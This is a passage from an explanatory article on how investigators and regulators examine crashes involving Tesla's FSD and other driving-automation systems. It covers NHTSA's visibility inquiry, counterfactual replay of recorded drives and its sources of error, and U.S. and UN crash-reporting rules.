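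The brake pedal data would be the place to start, as the accelerator data were in Katy. If the driver didn't brake, the alerts might show that the system stopped the car because he hadn't responded to them. Investigators would need to know what in the camera images had led to the stop only if both records suggested it was unprompted. Electrek says that Tesla holds data from the car, so Tesla can probably check at least the brake pedal data. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) write that by November 2026 the same kind of matching had linked three more fatal crashes to reports in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged.

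### The inquiry into poor visibility

NHTSA's inquiry into the nine crashes examines the system in more detail. The agency opened it in October 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the suspected defect is in a separate function that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. One of the nine crashes was fatal.

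Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. With fog or glare in the images, this may well be a perception failure. But if the finding comes from a list of detected objects, it is no more conclusive evidence of one than a missing box in UniAD or PARA-Drive.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024 and concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA doesn't say how Tesla worked this out. To prevent a crash, the new version would have had to recognise the conditions and warn the driver, who would then have had to react in time. An engineer can test the recognition and the warning by running the new version on the old recordings, but those recordings can't show how the driver would have responded.

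The July 2026 letter includes a similar question about a newer technique that Tesla calls direct photon counting, which the company says removes the effects of glare. For each crash, Tesla has to assess whether the technique would have improved detection and the system's response, or explain why it can't tell. If the technique uses sensor readings that ordinary video doesn't preserve, and the cars stored only ordinary video, the recordings can't show what the network would have received.

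Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars and all versions of FSD. Electrek (2026) describes its current stage as the last one before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In its letter, NHTSA asks which version was involved in each crash. Until those answers are public, it is too early to treat the nine crashes as failures of a single network, or to assume that an end-to-end network was involved.

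### Changing one thing and running the network again

Counterfactual replay is the direct way to answer such questions. An engineer changes one thing in the recorded scene, runs the same network on the changed version and compares the results. Experiments of this type include moving the bricks in Breakout and turning a green traffic light red in a recorded drive.

In the simplest version, the frames follow the recording regardless of what the model plans. Let $x_{1:t}$ be the recorded frames up to time $t$, $E$ the edit and $v$ the planned speed. The engineer computes $v(E(x_{1:t}))$ at each moment and compares it with $v(x_{1:t})$. For the car at dusk, $E$ could give the pedestrian a bright coat in every frame. Comparing plans is better than comparing explanations, because an edit can change a model's stated reasons while its path stays nearly the same.

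If the planned speed falls, the coat affected the plan, but this does not show that the car would have stopped in time. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the network starts to brake after half a second, the car stops after 20.7 metres. If it takes a second and a half, the car needs 34.6 metres and hits her.

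The simple version is an open-loop test, so it stops being accurate once the plan changes. For a closed-loop replay, something has to produce new frames:

$$x_{t+1} = G(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the scene, $a_t$ is the network's action, and $G$ produces the next view. In NVIDIA's 2016 tests, $G$ warped the recorded video to match the car's new position. A simulator such as CARLA can render the scene from any position and repeat it exactly, but its images look different from those of a real camera. Other methods reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the recorded drive or use a generative model to produce new video. Both can look more realistic than a simulator, but a reconstruction has little data for surfaces that the cameras never saw, and a generative model may produce surfaces that don't match the real ones.

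#### Errors from the edited images

An edit often changes more than the engineer intended. For example, Gagvani and colleagues' image model warped a whole scene while adding a stop sign. If a network brakes after such an edit, it may be responding to the unintended changes or to an unfamiliar picture.

The engineer can reduce this problem by also regenerating the scene with the same image model but no requested change. Suppose the planned speed is 50 km/h on the original recording, 46 on the unchanged regenerated version and 30 when the coat is bright. The image model alone caused a drop of 4 km/h, so the coat accounts for the remaining 16. This assumes that the image model distorts both versions in the same way. The engineer can also brighten something irrelevant by the same amount, such as a litter bin on the pavement. If the planned speed also drops for the bin, the driving system may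 be reacting to any bright patch.

An edit can also change too little. If the engineer erases a pedestrian but leaves her shadow, the video still contains evidence of her. If the network's output then stays the same, the engineer can conclude little about whether the pedestrian affected it.

#### Errors from traffic that doesn't react

In the simplest closed-loop tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. Suppose another car was following the car in the dusk example, 20 metres behind and at the same speed. In the replay with the bright coat, the first car brakes and stops after 13.8 metres. The following car doesn't slow down, because it had no reason to in the real drive, and it hits the stopped car 2.4 seconds after the braking began. A human driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would have stopped about six metres short.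 The replay therefore avoids one collision but adds another that probably would not have happened on a real road.

Programs that let the other cars react avoid this problem, but they replace recorded behaviour with assumptions. A simulation of the Florida stop in which every following driver brakes in time would show no crash, although a truck did hit the real car. The engineer can still use replay to find out what made the car stop, because the cause came before the truck arrived. The further the replay runs after the first changed action, the more its outcome depends on how the other drivers are modelled.

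#### What a changed outcome proves

Suppose the edit is clean and a rerun without the edit matches the original. If the outcome changes when the edit is applied, the edited thing was a cause of the failure in the sense of the first section. This result is specific to that network and scene, and it doesn't show where in the network the difference arose. To find out, the engineer would have to run the network on both the original and edited frames and compare the activations.

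An unchanged outcome is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the edit may have been too small or another cause may have been enough to produce the failure. The engineer therefore also has to try combinations of edits, and repeat each version many times if the results vary between runs.

Replay works best in a simulator, where researchers can restore the exact state before an error. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with agents that follow directions through buildings. Someone investigating a road crash can't restore the street to its state before the crash, so they have to work from what the car recorded.

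### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash within five days of hearing of it if driver assistance or automated driving was engaged at any time in the last 30 seconds and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car
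- an airbag inflated.

For automated systems that don't need constant supervision, the order also covers less serious crashes. The report includes the car's movement before the crash and what data are available. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. Tesla withheld all three in the Florida and Arizona cases. NHTSA can still read them, so the redactions limit only what outsiders can find out.

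The order doesn't require a company to explain why a system acted as it did or to keep a copy of the network. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the reports are meant to contain enough for the agency to pick out crashes that deserve a closer look. The order runs until April 2028.

The agency can demand almost any document under threat of fines, which can reach about $139 million for a series of violations. In its July letter, it uses this power to seek more direct information about the network than the reporting order requires. It asks for renderings of the planned path and for the logic that detects poor visibility. It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and for ten random samples for each condition that triggers the warning function. But these questions about training data concern the warning function, not the part that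 drives. In the letter, the agency doesn't ask for weights or activations, or tell Tesla to rerun the network on edited scenes.

UN vehicle rules, which many other countries apply, have a similar limit. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, and it requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on or off, when the driver overrode it and when it prompted the driver to take over, along with the software version. Such a record would be enough to answer the question that mattered in Katy, but it would not show why a network stopped the car.

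FSD falls under a different rule, UN Regulation 171, because the driver has to supervise it. The Netherlands approved FSD under that rule in April 2026. Popa reports that the Dutch authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't check how thoroughly the authority examined the network. When Popa wrote in September, an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

NHTSA is also planning a rule on how to assess automated driving, and would begin by asking for public comment. The entry published by the Office of Management and Budget refers to objective and repeatable tests of what a vehicle can do. Such tests could show that a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk without anyone examining the network's internals, but investigators would still have to find out why.
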